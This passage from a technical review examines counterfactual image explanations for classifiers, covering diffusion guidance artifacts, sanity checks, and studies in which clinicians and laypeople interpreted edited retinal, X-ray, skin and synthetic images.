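A generator can blend properties even if they don't always occur together in the training data. Ilanchezian and colleagues suggest that earlier GANs often produced unrealistic fundus photographs because their latent spaces mixed patient attributes with camera type, image quality and lighting. An edit meant to add disease could then also make the photograph look as if it came from another clinic.

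*Attribute amplification* is a form of blending in which an edit exaggerates attributes it should leave alone. Xia and colleagues (2024) described it in counterfactual generators they had fine-tuned with predictors, networks that predict attributes from an image. In *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) found a second cause in diffusion models that take a list of attributes as input.

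These models often use a technique called classifier-free guidance to make a requested change more visible. At each denoising step, the program estimates the noise once with the attributes $c$ and once without them, written $\varnothing$, and combines the two estimates:

$$\epsilon = (1-\omega)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing) + \omega\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)$$

A weight $\omega$ above 1 moves the image further in the direction of the attributes. In terms of probability, the program aims at images $x_t$ in proportion to

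$$p(x_t)\,p(c\mid x_t)^{\omega}$$

A request to add disease to a woman's scan and keep everything else the same puts both "diseased" and "female" in the list $c$. Suppose two possible images are equally common and equally diseased, but one looks female with a probability of 0.80 and the other with a probability of 0.99. Without extra guidance, the program favours the second by a factor of 1.24. With $\omega = 3$, the factor is about 1.9. The scan therefore drifts towards a more typically female one, although the request was only to add disease.

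Xia and colleagues divide the attributes into groups and give each group its own weight, so that the program can strengthen "diseased" and leave "female" at normal strength. They report fewer unwanted changes in both everyday and medical images, without retraining the diffusion model. Someone must specify beforehand which attributes the change should affect. The method also assumes that the groups are independent of one another given the noisy image, and it does nothing for unlisted attributes. The Tübingen group's retinal diffusion model cannot amplify attributes this way because it received no labels.

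### Features that appear early

When an image is edited gradually, signs of the target class may appear before the classifier's prediction changes. Ilanchezian and colleagues make this criticism of *Explaining in Style*'s StyleGAN edits for diabetic macular edema. The criticism could describe two situations, only one of which is a fault.

In the harmless case, the classifier responds from the start, but its probability barely moves at first. If the first few yellow deposits raise the logit from −6 to −3, the probability rises only from 0.002 to 0.05. Adding the same number of deposits again raises the probability to 0.5. The early deposits account for half the rise in the logit, so an expert would be right to take them seriously.

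In the other situation, the logit does not change either. The generator is adding features that accompany the disease in its training data, but the classifier responds only to something that appears later in the series. Plotting the logit for each image would distinguish the two situations, while plotting the probability or noting where the classifier's answer changes would not.

### Features of another classifier

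With cone projection, an edit may show features that only the second, robust classifier uses. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* measured how often this happens by testing a random, untrained classifier. Such a classifier's gradients are meaningless, so the edits should have shown no features of the target class.

The test edited 300 photographs from six classes, for example to turn cheetahs into leopards. The random classifier assigned none of the edited images to the target class, but five trained classifiers, used as an independent check, assigned between 14 and 23 per cent of them to it. Without cone projection, these figures fell to between 0 and 4 per cent, so nearly all the target-class features had come from the robust classifier.

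The result for ConvNeXt, an accurate ordinary classifier, is harder to interpret. The other classifiers recognised the target class in 28 to 54 per cent of the edits made for ConvNeXt with cone projection, but in only 1 to 20 per cent of those made without it. ConvNeXt itself still assigned about 83 per cent of the latter to the target class. The robust gradients may have added features that matter only to the robust classifier, which the result for the random classifier shows is possible, or they may have brought out features that ConvNeXt uses but that its own noisy gradients obscure.

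The study recommends discarding every edit that the classifier under study does not assign to the target class. This would have removed all the edits for the random classifier, but it would not remove edits that mix features the classifier uses with features it ignores. For example, if the robust classifier contributes both spots and a yellow tint, and the classifier under study responds only to the spots, the edit passes with the tint included. Ilanchezian and colleagues acknowledge that the generated features may depend to some extent on how researchers make a classifier robust.

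### One black box explaining another

*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, published in September 2026, argues against generative methods in general because they explain one black box with another. A viewer cannot tell whether a change reflects the classifier, the generator's model of a normal image, or a chance result of the search. The paper proposes turning "healthy" images into "diseased" ones without a generator, using pixel values from real images.

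The method relies on ReX, a program that finds which pixels are enough for a classifier's answer. ReX covers different parts of an image, usually with black, and records which combinations leave the answer unchanged. It then repeats this with smaller parts. The pixels that suffice form a *sufficient explanation*. If covering those same pixels also changes the answer, they form a *complete explanation*, which is usually larger. To edit an image, the method proceeds as follows:

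1. Among reference images that the classifier calls diseased, find the one closest to the image.
2. Look up the pixels in ReX's explanation for that reference image and collect their values.
3. Place a small rectangle on the image, either at the centre of those pixels' location or wherever a clinician chooses.
4. Move each pixel value in the rectangle one step towards the nearest collected value and run the classifier. Repeat until the answer changes or the image is too far from the original.
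5. If the answer does not change, try a larger rectangle. If it does, smooth the edges.

The paper tested the method on 560 brain MRI slices and 277 photographs of skin lesions, all of which existing classifiers had classified as negative. An edit counted as a success if it changed the classifier's answer and kept the image within a set distance of the original. The complete explanations worked best under tight limits, succeeding for 85 per cent of the brain slices at an LPIPS distance of 0.25 and for 67 per cent of the skin photographs at 0.48. GANterfactual, which uses a GAN, and MoPaDi, which uses a diffusion model, made much larger changes. They succeeded on more of the skin photographs once the limit was loose enough, but often by replacing much of the picture.

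To support its objection, the paper measured how much the images differed from one another before and after editing. GANterfactual's edited images were far more alike than the originals, which suggests that the GAN had learned one narrow transformation and applied it to every image. An expert who saw the same change in many pairs of original and edited images might mistake this effect of the generator for the classifier's most reliable sign.

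The method transfers pixel values but not their arrangement, so it can show that a brighter patch is enough for the classifier to predict "tumour", but not what texture or shape the classifier responds to. The patch need not resemble disease. The paper accepts this because its aim is to audit the classifier, and a meaningless patch that triggers a diagnosis is a fault worth finding. But such a patch offers little to an ophthalmologist who hopes to learn a new sign of disease. The paper does not test whether clinicians find the images useful, leaving that to future work.

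Even without a generator, the choice of reference image, the shape of the rectangle and the colour that ReX uses to cover pixels all affect the result. An image with blacked-out areas is also unlike anything seen in a clinic. The algorithm as printed does not rerun the classifier after smoothing the edges.

The main argument for keeping a generator is that without a model of realistic images, the search tends to find adversarial noise. Bender and colleagues tested this on their images of squares by removing the diffusion model from SCE. The edits then changed the classifier's answer on 48.5 per cent of images, down from 100 per cent. Only 41.4 per cent of those changes also worked on a retrained copy of the classifier, compared with 96.1 per cent for the full method. Most of the successful edits made without the diffusion model therefore relied on quirks of the original classifier's weights.

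This is good evidence that the search needs a constraint, but instead of using a generator, the search could confine the edit to a small rectangle and to pixel values from real images. It is unknown whether this keeps out adversarial changes. The September 2026 paper measures whether the classifier's answer changes and how similar the images are, but it does not test the edits on a retrained copy of the classifier. For now, the method looks more useful for checking a generator than for replacing one.

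### Why realism makes an artifact harder to catch

Ophthalmologists easily recognised the false vessels in the sparse edits as faults, so they could disregard them. A better generator might cover the same lesion with a vessel that branches and tapers correctly, which would be just as unfaithful but give the expert no reason to doubt it. GAN training encourages this directly because the discriminator penalises changes that look generated, whether or not the classifier uses them. The artifacts that remain are those that could belong in a real photograph. Cohen and colleagues had to mark some of their invented tumours with arrows because they were hard to spot.

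Better generators can also weaken numerical tests. *GRAIL* (2026) explains classifiers of time series, which are sequences of measurements. It compares splicing other values into part of a series with having a generator fill that part realistically. More powerful generators produced output that was closer to the spliced version. The measured faithfulness could then rise even as the two versions lost the difference that made the measurement meaningful.

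*GRAIL* therefore also tests the generator directly, by checking whether real values fall within its predicted ranges as often as they should. The error was between 0.23 and 0.40, where 0 is perfect, and the predictions were poorly calibrated on the same kinds of data for which the explanations had scored as most faithful. These results may not carry over to images, but they are a reason to test a generator separately from the explanations it produces.

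### Checks on the generated images

Several checks need only the classifier, the generator and more computing time. Tests on real photographs are a separate matter.

One check is to **randomise the classifier**, which researchers first did with saliency maps. *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers* (2020) does this in two ways. One replaces the classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer. The other retrains the classifier on images with shuffled labels, so that what it learns is unrelated to the real classes. The maps should change completely in both cases, and they did. For counterfactual images, the equivalent is to repeat the edits with the randomised classifier and look for signs of disease. Any that still appear come from the generator or from a second classifier.

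Passing this check is weak evidence of faithfulness. An edit could contain the right haemorrhages and an irrelevant change of tint, and both could disappear when the weights are randomised. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) reports that saliency methods score differently on randomisation checks than on tests that cover parts of the image and measure how the prediction changes.

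Bender and colleagues train a copy to imitate the original classifier, starting from different random weights, and count how many successful edits also change the copy's prediction. They ran this test on the squares and on photographs of faces in which they had planted a corner copyright tag that correlated with smiling.

| Method | Faces: answer changed | Faces: of these, also changed for the copy | Squares: answer changed | Squares: of these, also changed for the copy |
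|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 3.4% | 100.0% |
| DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 31.9% | 28.4% |
| FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% | 24.0% | 36.7% |
| SCE | 94.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 96.1% |

DiME did well on the faces by the usual measure, changing 88.5 per cent of the classifier's answers, but only about one in eight of those changes carried over to the copy. All four methods use a diffusion model, so a generator alone is not enough to prevent adversarial edits.

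The comparison may favour SCE, because SCE follows the gradients of a smoothed copy of the classifier and so resembles the test. On faces without the tag, ACE did better than SCE, with 98.0 per cent against 92.6. The test also fails a faithful edit if the edit exposes a quirk that the original classifier depends on but its copies lack.

Researchers can repeat the edits with a different generator and check whether the same feature appears again, as diving cages did in edits towards "white shark". Agreement is less convincing if both generators were trained on the same photographs, because both may omit the same rare signs or blend the same two properties.

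**A researcher can test each change separately.** Suppose an edit towards retinopathy adds haemorrhages but also narrows some vessels, and the classifier's probability rises from 0.10 to 0.95. The researcher can copy only the haemorrhages into the original photograph, then only the narrowed vessels. If the probabilities are 0.93 and 0.11, the narrowing is probably an artifact of the generator. To test the false vessels in the sparse edits, the researcher could fill the lesion with background colour instead and see whether the probability stays the same.

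This is the most direct check for an added feature, but copying can leave visible seams that also affect the classifier. It doesn't suit changes that cover the whole picture, such as tint, which the researcher must apply separately. A low score for one change alone may be misleading if the classifier responds only to a combination of changes, so it also helps to test the full edit without that change.

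**Measure what else moved.** Bender and colleagues used a separate network to score 40 attributes of each face before and after an edit. They calculated

$$\text{sparsity} = 1 - \frac{\text{average change in the other attributes}}{\text{largest change in any attribute}}$$

A score of 1 means only one attribute moved. For edits that added or removed a smile, the four methods averaged between 0.71 and 0.79, so the other 39 attributes moved, on average, about 21% to 29% as far as the one that moved most. Some of that movement may come from the scoring network, which can confuse attributes that often occur together, such as a smile and raised cheeks.

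Researchers have a ready-made list of attributes for faces. For retinas, they could measure vessel width, optic disc colour and overall brightness, and predict age, sex and camera type from both images. They would still miss a change in any feature they hadn't thought to measure.

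## What specialists named when they were shown the edits

An expert who looks at an edited image has to notice the change and name it. To draw a medical conclusion, the expert also has to explain why the change helps the classifier. People can succeed at one of these steps and fail at the next. Lang and colleagues describe how several people interpreted one edit, made for the classifier that predicts low haemoglobin from photographs of the outer eye. Machine learning researchers called the change "eye makeup". A medical expert pointed out that women wear eye makeup more often than men and tend to have lower haemoglobin. A wider panel then noticed that only the thickness and density of black eyeliner were changing. The researchers had seen the change but named it too broadly, and the medical expert's explanation depended on facts about men and women that are not in the image.

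### Whether laypeople see and name the same thing

*Explaining in Style* includes two studies with laypeople. The first mainly tests whether people can tell the attributes apart by eye. Participants watched four short animations, each showing an image in which one attribute changes. The two on the left showed the same attribute. Participants had to pick which of the two on the right also showed it, so guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time. The study compared the top six attributes that StylEx found for each classifier with the top six from the earlier method of Wu and colleagues, which trains its generator without the classifier.

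| Classifier | Correct matches, StylEx | Correct matches, earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 96.0% | 78.3% |
| Perceived age | 98.3% | 85.0% |
| Healthy or sick leaf | 91.6% | 91.0% |
| Cat or dog | 93.3% | 65.0% |

After allowing for lucky guesses, the two scores for cats and dogs correspond to recognising the match in about 87 and 30 per cent of trials.

Participants could pick the match without being able to name the attribute, for example because both animations changed something near the mouth. They could also recognise attributes that hardly affect the classifier. With leaves, they matched attributes from StylEx and the earlier method about equally well, but changing up to ten of the earlier method's attributes reversed the classifier's answer for only 14.6 per cent of the images, far fewer than with StylEx.

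In the second study, different participants watched four animations of one attribute and described the most prominent change in one to four words. For the strongest attribute of the perceived-age classifier, everyone used the word "glasses". For every StylEx attribute except one, all the descriptions had a word in common. With the earlier method, this happened for fewer than half of the attributes. The main text does not give the number of participants, and a small group would agree on a word more easily than a large one.

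This study used only images of faces, cats and dogs, because laypeople know them well and were more likely to choose similar words for them. Neither study included retinal images. Anyone can name a pair of glasses, but many people would have no word for a change they noticed in a retina. Specialists have more words, but most of these are for signs that other specialists have already described.

### How the Google panel worked

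In their medical study, Lang and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, applied StylEx to eight classifiers. Three used photographs of the outer eye to predict cataract, low haemoglobin and high HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months. Another three used fundus photographs to predict smoking, high systolic blood pressure and sex. The last two used chest X-rays to predict whether the X-ray was abnormal and whether the patient was Black.

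A panel reviewed the resulting attributes. It included a cardiothoracic radiologist with 18 years of experience for the X-rays. For the eye images, the main text mentions one ophthalmologist, but the supplement lists two, with 9 and 12 years of experience. The other members were two machine learning engineers, two epidemiologists with expertise in social factors, a specialist in human–computer interaction and a scientist who had worked across several medical fields.

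The panel looked at one attribute at a time, in five animated images that also showed how the classifier's prediction changed. The clinicians wrote the first descriptions, and the social scientists read these and added their own notes. Then all the members read everything and searched the literature in their own fields. Finally, they met to discuss each attribute and usually agreed, though they didn't have to.

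This agreement is weak evidence that a name is right, because one or two clinicians chose the name and the others had it in front of them from the start. The study does not report what several specialists called the same change before seeing one another's notes. The clinicians also knew what each classifier predicted. An ophthalmologist who knows that a classifier predicts blood pressure will look at the arteries first, since high blood pressure is known to narrow them.

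The automatic search found 42 attributes across the eight classifiers, but the panel had time to discuss only 15. One expert in each field chose them, preferring changes that were easy to see, physiologically plausible and distinct from one another. This left out the attributes that would have been hardest to name, so the share of the 15 that the panel could interpret is weak evidence of how many of the other 27 it could have interpreted.

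| Classifier predicts | Change that makes the prediction more likely | Panel's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Cataract | Spokes reaching from the edge of the lens towards its centre | Known sign |
| Cataract | Dimmer red reflex (light reflected from the retina) | Known sign |
| Low haemoglobin | Fainter vessels in the conjunctiva, the membrane over the white of the eye | Known sign |
| High blood pressure | Narrower retinal arterioles (small arteries) | Known sign |
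| Smoking | Wider retinal veins | Known, but hard to separate from heart disease |
| Abnormal X-ray | Larger left ventricle of the heart | Known sign |
| Abnormal X-ray | Wider mediastinum (the space between the lungs) or more prominent aorta | Known sign |
| Abnormal X-ray | Darker image | Probably reflects portable X-ray machines |
| Low haemoglobin | Thicker, denser eyeliner | Probably reflects sex and age |
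| Black patient | Lower collarbones | Probably reflects how the X-ray was taken |
| Black patient | Smaller upper lungs | Probably reflects social and environmental factors |
| Black patient | More conspicuous bones | Possibly bone density, cause left open |
| High HbA1c | Thinner corneal arcus (a pale ring around the cornea) | Probably reflects which patients were in the dataset |
| High HbA1c | Paler eyelid margin | Possible new sign |
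| Male sex | More visible vessels in the choroid, the layer behind the retina | Contrary to earlier research, cause left open |

### What the known signs establish

The known signs test the method, because nobody specified them when training the classifier or the generator. The cataract labels came from ophthalmologists' notes on the patients' photographs, so the classifier had learned to reproduce a judgement that people make by eye. Finding the spokes shows that StylEx can recover a sign that certainly exists. The blood pressure labels came from a measurement at the visit, not from anyone's reading of the retina. Finding narrowed arterioles is therefore a harder test, and better evidence that StylEx can find a real sign of a condition that the photograph does not define.

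These results are less informative about the experts, because an ophthalmologist only has to recognise a textbook sign in its expected location to name a narrowed arteriole.

In a June 2024 summary, Lang and colleagues sort interpretations into four categories, which are known associations, associations in the clinical literature that may need more statistical work, new associations, and probable confounding or other bias. An attribute's category depends partly on how long someone searches the literature after seeing it, because a large literature contains some support for many associations, including weak ones.

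The panel also used the edits to argue against some explanations. In the edit with a larger left ventricle, only one part of the heart grew, so the panel thought it unlikely that the animation showed a heartbeat. In another edit, the mediastinum widened but the heart did not. The panel concluded that the patient's position or a portable machine was probably not responsible, since either should also have made the heart look larger. This second argument is weaker than it looks because StylEx searches for coordinates that change one thing at a time, so the heart may have stayed the same size because a different coordinate controls its size.

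### Eyeliner and dark X-rays

The eyeliner edit also made the classifier more likely to predict that the person was female, which supports the explanation based on sex. A stronger check would be to compare women of similar age. If those with thicker eyeliner still had lower haemoglobin, sex and age could not be the whole explanation. The panel suggested running the model on each sex separately, but the study does not report doing so.

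The panel also asked whether the association would appear with darker skin or other colours of eyeliner. The answer matters for naming the feature as well as explaining it, because "eyeliner" and "dark contrast along the eyelid" both describe the animation but lead to different predictions for someone who wears silver eyeliner.

The explanation of the X-ray attribute is harder to assess because the study is inconsistent about what the edit did. In the results section and the supplement, a prediction of "abnormal" is associated with overexposed, darker images, but in the abstract and the discussion it is associated with underexposed ones. The revised preprint of July 2024, which came three months after the journal article, has the same inconsistency.

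The panel's explanation would fit either direction. Healthy patients usually stand in a radiology room while the X-rays pass from back to front (PA). Hospital staff often X-ray very sick patients in bed with a portable machine, which sends the rays from front to back (AP). According to the panel, portable images vary more in quality and are more often overexposed, but can also be underexposed. A classifier could therefore learn to associate either fault with illness.

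If an explanation fits both results, neither result supports it much. The panel proposed looking at sitting and standing X-rays separately, which would test the explanation properly. If darker images still counted as abnormal among patients who all stood for a PA image, the portable machine could not be responsible. The panel also listed other possibilities, including changes in hospital procedures over time and differences between digital and film X-rays, each of which would need its own test.

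### When an attribute ran against expectation

Two attributes had the opposite effect to what the panel expected, and in both cases the panel found an explanation in the dataset. Such explanations are often right, since hospital datasets have many peculiarities, but for the same reason someone who keeps looking will often find one that fits. An explanation deserves more confidence if it also predicts something that could have turned out to be false.

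The first case was corneal arcus. The medical experts initially saw this edit without knowing which way the prediction moved. They expected arcus to make high HbA1c more likely, because arcus becomes more common with age and blood sugar control tends to worsen over time. Instead, a thicker arcus lowered the classifier's predicted probability of high HbA1c. It also raised the predicted probability that the patient was over 60, as expected.

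People who knew the dataset suggested survivorship bias. The photographs came from a Los Angeles screening programme for diabetic eye disease that referred its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older patients who remained would be healthier than older diabetics in general. Lang and colleagues plotted HbA1c and rates of diabetic eye disease against age to check this, and report that the plots supported the explanation.

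This check would have ruled out age as the explanation for the reversed effect if HbA1c had risen with age in these patients. But the plots do not show that referrals caused the pattern, which could also arise, for example, if people who develop diabetes late in life have a milder form. The plots also do not show that the classifier uses arcus only as a clue to age. Researchers could test that by comparing patients of the same age. If those with a thicker arcus still had lower HbA1c, the panel would need another explanation.

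The second case was collarbone position: higher collarbones made the classifier less likely to predict that a patient was Black. The panel expected the opposite, because collarbones tend to appear higher in portable AP images, and they expected Black patients to have more of these images since studies report that they are hospitalised more often. The panel also considered curvature of the upper spine, which can make the collarbones appear lower and is common in people with low bone density. But low bone density is less strongly associated with Black patients, so this would also have made higher collarbones more likely to be linked to Black patients.

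The group then counted the AP images in this dataset, which made up 68.9 per cent of the X-rays of Black patients and 75.9 per cent of those of white patients. That difference is in the right direction to explain the attribute, and equal shares or the opposite difference would have counted against the explanation. However, the group made the count after two other explanations had failed, and it still calls for more investigation.

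The difference is also small. Taking all the patients who were not Black together, 24.9 per cent of their X-rays were PA images, compared with 31.1 per cent for Black patients. A classifier that knew only whether an image was PA or AP would have an AUC of

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{0.311-0.249}{2} \approx 0.53$$

The actual classifier had an AUC of 0.96. The type of image may explain why the collarbones have some effect, particularly if the classifier combines them with other features, but image type alone explains almost none of the classifier's accuracy. A better test would use only PA images. If the collarbones affected the prediction just as much in those images, the panel's explanation would be wrong.

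Expected results received less of this scrutiny. For most attributes, the supplement lists questions for further research, but for narrowed arterioles it lists none. A dataset can also produce an expected result for the wrong reason. If people with high blood pressure in the dataset were older than the rest, for instance, age might account for part of the association with narrowed arterioles.

### The pale eyelid margin

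The attribute that Lang and colleagues present most clearly as a possible discovery is a paler eyelid margin, which made the classifier more likely to predict an HbA1c of at least 9 per cent. The panel suggested that the pallor might be a sign of disease in the meibomian glands, which open along the eyelid margin and produce the oily part of the tear film. The study cites two papers that share authors for the link between this disease and diabetes.

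All the patients in this dataset had diabetes, so the classifier was separating diabetics with high HbA1c from those with lower levels. To explain the classifier's predictions, gland disease would have to be more common or more severe in diabetics with higher blood sugar, not just more common in diabetics than in other people. Lang and colleagues mention elevated blood sugar as a possible factor, but say the mechanism is poorly understood.

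The classifier is also the weakest of the eight, with an AUC of 0.70. It and the smoking classifier are well below the group's threshold of about 0.8. A weak classifier can still use a real sign, but there is less reason to think that any particular feature it relies on is very informative about the patient.

The panel listed several other explanations for the pallor, including medications, irritants, hygiene and makeup. "Pallor" could also be the wrong name for the change, because a lighter strip along the eyelid could be pale tissue, a thicker tear film that reflects more light, or makeup. An ophthalmologist could tell these apart more easily by examining the patients' eyelids than by looking at an animation.

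### Changes that experts could see but not describe

Lang and colleagues acknowledge, without giving a number, that for some attributes the experts could see the change but could not clearly describe or explain it. The panel's 15 attributes were chosen partly for clarity, so the panel probably never discussed most of these cases.

The animations made the changes easy to see. The edits were large, and some animations flickered between two frames, which can reveal a shift that someone would miss in two photographs side by side. But neither technique helps an expert who has no word for the change.

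Experts may be unable to name an attribute for at least three reasons. The classifier may use a real sign that nobody has described, which would be the most valuable result. The coordinate may mix several changes that have no common name. Or the generator may have produced something that does not occur in real eyes. Experts cannot tell which reason applies just because they cannot describe the change, so these attributes need further study before anyone dismisses them. Choosing attributes for clarity and plausibility favours familiar signs, although the group hopes to find unfamiliar ones.

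### Two dermatologists who worked separately

In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023), DeGrave, Cai and colleagues took more precautions to keep the experts' judgements independent. The journal version is *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023). Lang, Traynis and Liu, three members of the Google group, wrote a favourable commentary on it, *Explaining counterfactual images* (2023).

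The study examined five classifiers for distinguishing melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless lesions that resemble it. Two came from smartphone apps, two from academic research and one from a design that had won a competition. For each classifier, the group trained a version of progressive exaggeration, the GAN method of Singla and colleagues, to edit every photograph into two versions, one that the classifier labeled benign and one that it labeled malignant.

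The dermatologists compared the two edits with each other, so changes that the generator makes to every image would not show up as differences. If the generator blurs hair in all its output, for instance, hair will be blurred in both edits.

The group also changed the discriminator, which in the original method compares an edited image with real images that have a similar classifier score. This can reward the generator for copying anything common in those images, whether or not the classifier uses it. In the new version, the discriminator compares the edits with real images of any score. Training only discourages irrelevant changes, and two properties can still change together, so DeGrave and colleagues go too far in concluding that every attribute that differs within a pair matters to the classifier. The group itself says that darker skin in its edits could reflect either skin tone or lighting.

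Two board-certified dermatologists, each with six years of experience, judged the pairs separately. They did not know which edit the classifier called malignant or which classifier it was. The contributions statement credits two of the authors, Zhuo Ran Cai and Roxana Daneshjou, with analysing the edited images, so the judges were probably members of the research team. The procedure was as follows:

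1. The group discarded pairs that failed to get the intended answers from the classifier. It also discarded images in which either dermatologist saw artifacts.
2. It kept 192 original photographs whose edits had passed for all five classifiers, which gave 960 pairs.
3. For each pair, the dermatologists said which image looked more like melanoma, then listed the attributes that differed and the direction of each difference.
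4. In the first 100 pairs, they used their own words. The group then combined similar phrases, such as "more skin lines" and "skin lines more prominent", into a list of standard terms.
5. For the remaining pairs, they chose from this list but could still add new terms.

This let the experts name things nobody had anticipated and made their answers easy to count. The standard list may also have made later answers more alike, because choosing a listed term is easier than thinking of one.

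The study scored each attribute by averaging how often each of the two dermatologists reported it, and did not require them to agree. If one dermatologist reported pinker skin in 40 per cent of the pairs and the other never did, the attribute would score 20 per cent, the same as if both had reported it in the same 20 per cent of pairs. The first result would suggest that the name depends on who is looking, but the average cannot be used to tell the two results apart.

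The main text uses Cohen's kappa to report how well each dermatologist agreed with a classifier on which image looked more malignant. A kappa of 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. These figures do not measure whether the two dermatologists gave the same names to the changes. Scanoma, one of the apps, agreed best with the dermatologists, but other classifiers were better at recognising melanoma.

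The dermatologists reported a darker lesion in most pairs, more often than any other attribute. It usually made the classifiers more likely to predict melanoma, much as it would a dermatologist. They also named changes outside the lesion, including hair, brown spots and pinker skin, and their effects varied between classifiers. Darker surrounding skin consistently made a melanoma prediction more likely. This was most common with the competition classifier, whose training images showed only light skin.

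DeGrave and colleagues tested one of the names, "pinker", directly. If it was accurate, making an ordinary photograph pinker should shift each classifier's output in the same direction as the edits had. They changed the colours of 20,260 photographs and ran all five classifiers again. The directions matched the dermatologists' reports. Pinker photographs got more benign predictions from DeepDerm, one of the academic classifiers, and more malignant ones from Scanoma. The test also supported the group's interpretation that the edits had changed the lighting or colour balance of the whole image, not the skin itself.

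This tested a name without anyone having to explain why pinkness goes with melanoma in the training data. It worked because a program can change a photograph's colour and little else. The group had no similar way to test most of the other names because no reliable tool could, for example, add an irregular pigment pattern to a lesion without altering anything else.

The counts also depend on what the dermatologists could notice. DeGrave and colleagues warn that a subtle change may have a large effect on a classifier but rarely appear in the results. The dermatologists could enter any attribute they saw and could describe, but a pattern that matters only to a classifier might have no description in dermatology.

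## Whether viewers can tell which features a model relies on

For most of the differences that the dermatologists named in edited skin lesions, nobody could check whether a classifier used the feature. To measure how often viewers are right, researchers need a classifier whose features they already know. They can get one by planting features in the training images, as Bender and colleagues did with their squares, and confirming that the classifier has learned them.

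Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, used pictures of synthetic animals to test whether viewers can tell which features a model relies on. They also tested whether counterfactual images help people more than ordinary images sorted by the classifier's output, which need no generator.

### The animals of Two4Two

Two4Two is a program that draws abstract animals from eight blocks, four for the spine and four for the legs. One pair of legs stays in an extended position and the other slides along the spine. The sliding legs are closer to the middle of the body in an animal called Peeky and further out in one called Stretchy. A number from 0 to 1 sets the position of the sliding legs. Peekies go up to 0.52 and Stretchies start at 0.48, so between those values the legs do not show which animal it is.

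The program also controls the animal's colour (from red to blue), the shape of its blocks (from cubes to spheres), its posture and the colour of the background. Sixt and colleagues linked two of these properties to the class:

- **Colour.** Where the leg positions overlap, Stretchies are more often red and Peekies more often blue. Colour therefore helps with exactly the animals that the legs leave undecided. Away from the overlap, the link gradually disappears.
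- **Shape.** Clear Peekies have mostly cubic blocks and clear Stretchies mostly round ones. Near the overlap, shape is random, so it adds nothing to what the legs already show.

Background and posture had no connection with the class.

A network may ignore a planted feature, so the group measured what theirs had learned. They drew pairs of images that differed in one property, ran the network on both, and recorded how far the logit moved and how often the prediction changed. They also fitted a line relating the change in the logit to the change in the property. Its $R^2$ is close to 1 if changing the property pushes the logit in a consistent direction, and close to 0 if the direction is random.

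| Property changed | Answer changed | Median change in logit | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 2.49 | 0.933 |
| Colour | 7.1% | 0.89 | 0.751 |
| Shape | 3.9% | 0.58 | 0.307 |
| Bending (part of posture) | 3.6% | 0.61 | 0.000 |
| Background | 2.6% | 0.52 | 0.006 |

Sixt and colleagues count leg position, colour and block shape as relevant, and background and posture as irrelevant. The distinction between shape and posture rests entirely on the direction of their effects. Bending the animal changed the network's answer almost as often as changing the shape of its blocks, and moved the logit slightly more. A person who called posture relevant was wrong by the group's definition, although the network's answer depended on posture to some extent. Even with full control over the images, researchers have to decide what counts as using a feature.

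### Editing with an invertible network

The network was invertible, so it could act as both classifier and generator. A function $\varphi$ turns an image $x$ into a list of features $z = \varphi(x)$, and the logit is a weighted sum of these features plus a constant:

$$f(x) = w^{T}z + b$$

To edit the image, the program adds a multiple $\alpha$ of the weight vector $w$ to the features and then runs the network backwards:

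$$\tilde{x} = \varphi^{-1}(z + \alpha w)$$

The new logit follows directly:

$$f(\tilde{x}) = w^{T}(z+\alpha w) + b = f(x) + \alpha\, w^{T}w$$

The program can therefore calculate the step that gives any desired score without searching. In an invented case with two features, $w = (2, 1)$, $b = 0$ and a positive logit means Stretchy. An animal with $z = (-1, 0.5)$ has a logit of $-1.5$, or a probability of about 0.18 for Stretchy. Since $w^{T}w = 5$, raising the logit by 3 requires $\alpha = 3/5 = 0.6$. The new features are $(0.2, 1.1)$, which give a logit of 1.5 and a probability of about 0.82.

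The group trained the network to classify animals and, at the same time, to map its images to a simple statistical distribution. The second objective keeps the edited images realistic. The network classified 96.7 per cent of test images correctly. The method only works for invertible classifiers, so a hospital with an ordinary classifier would have to train a new one, which might rely on different features.

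### Counterfactuals against a plain grid

Sixt and colleagues recruited 240 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and randomly assigned 80 to each of three displays:

- **The plain grid** had ten rows and five columns of unedited images. The columns ran from "very certain" for one animal, through "unsure", to "very certain" for the other.
- **The counterfactual grid** had the same layout, but each row showed a single animal edited to five different scores. Participants did not see the unedited original.
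- **The concept display** showed images with highlighted regions, which marked patterns that a program had found in the network's internal activations.

The participants were laypeople with academic degrees. They watched three tutorial videos and had to pass comprehension tests. They then marked each of the five properties as relevant or irrelevant to the system and explained each choice in writing, with a bonus of £0.40 for every correct answer. The researchers registered their hypotheses and main analysis in advance, and predicted that participants would do better with counterfactuals than with the plain grid. In a preliminary study with the plain grid, only 49 per cent of participants had recognised that colour was relevant, which left room for improvement.

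After the group removed people whose written answers were copied or showed a serious misunderstanding, 192 remained.

| Correct answers | Counterfactuals (62 people) | Plain grid (71 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 100.0% | 85.9% |
| Colour | 82.3% | 59.2% |
| Shape | 90.3% | 93.0% |
| Background | 79.0% | 95.8% |
| Posture | 71.0% | 70.4% |
| Overall | 84.5% | 80.8% |

The overall difference was not statistically significant ($P = 0.441$). People who saw the concept display were right about 32 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. Someone who marked all five properties as relevant would have scored 60 per cent, because three of them were.

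Participants did better with counterfactuals on leg position and colour, and worse on the background. All three differences were significant after correction for multiple tests, although the researchers had not planned these comparisons. The colour result is the most encouraging, because colour was the harder of the two planted biases to find in the plain grid. That grid mixes red and blue animals in every column, so people have to notice a tendency among many exceptions. Many didn't accept exceptions at all. One participant argued that colour could not matter because there were blue animals of both kinds. In a counterfactual row, the viewer can watch one animal change colour as its score changes.

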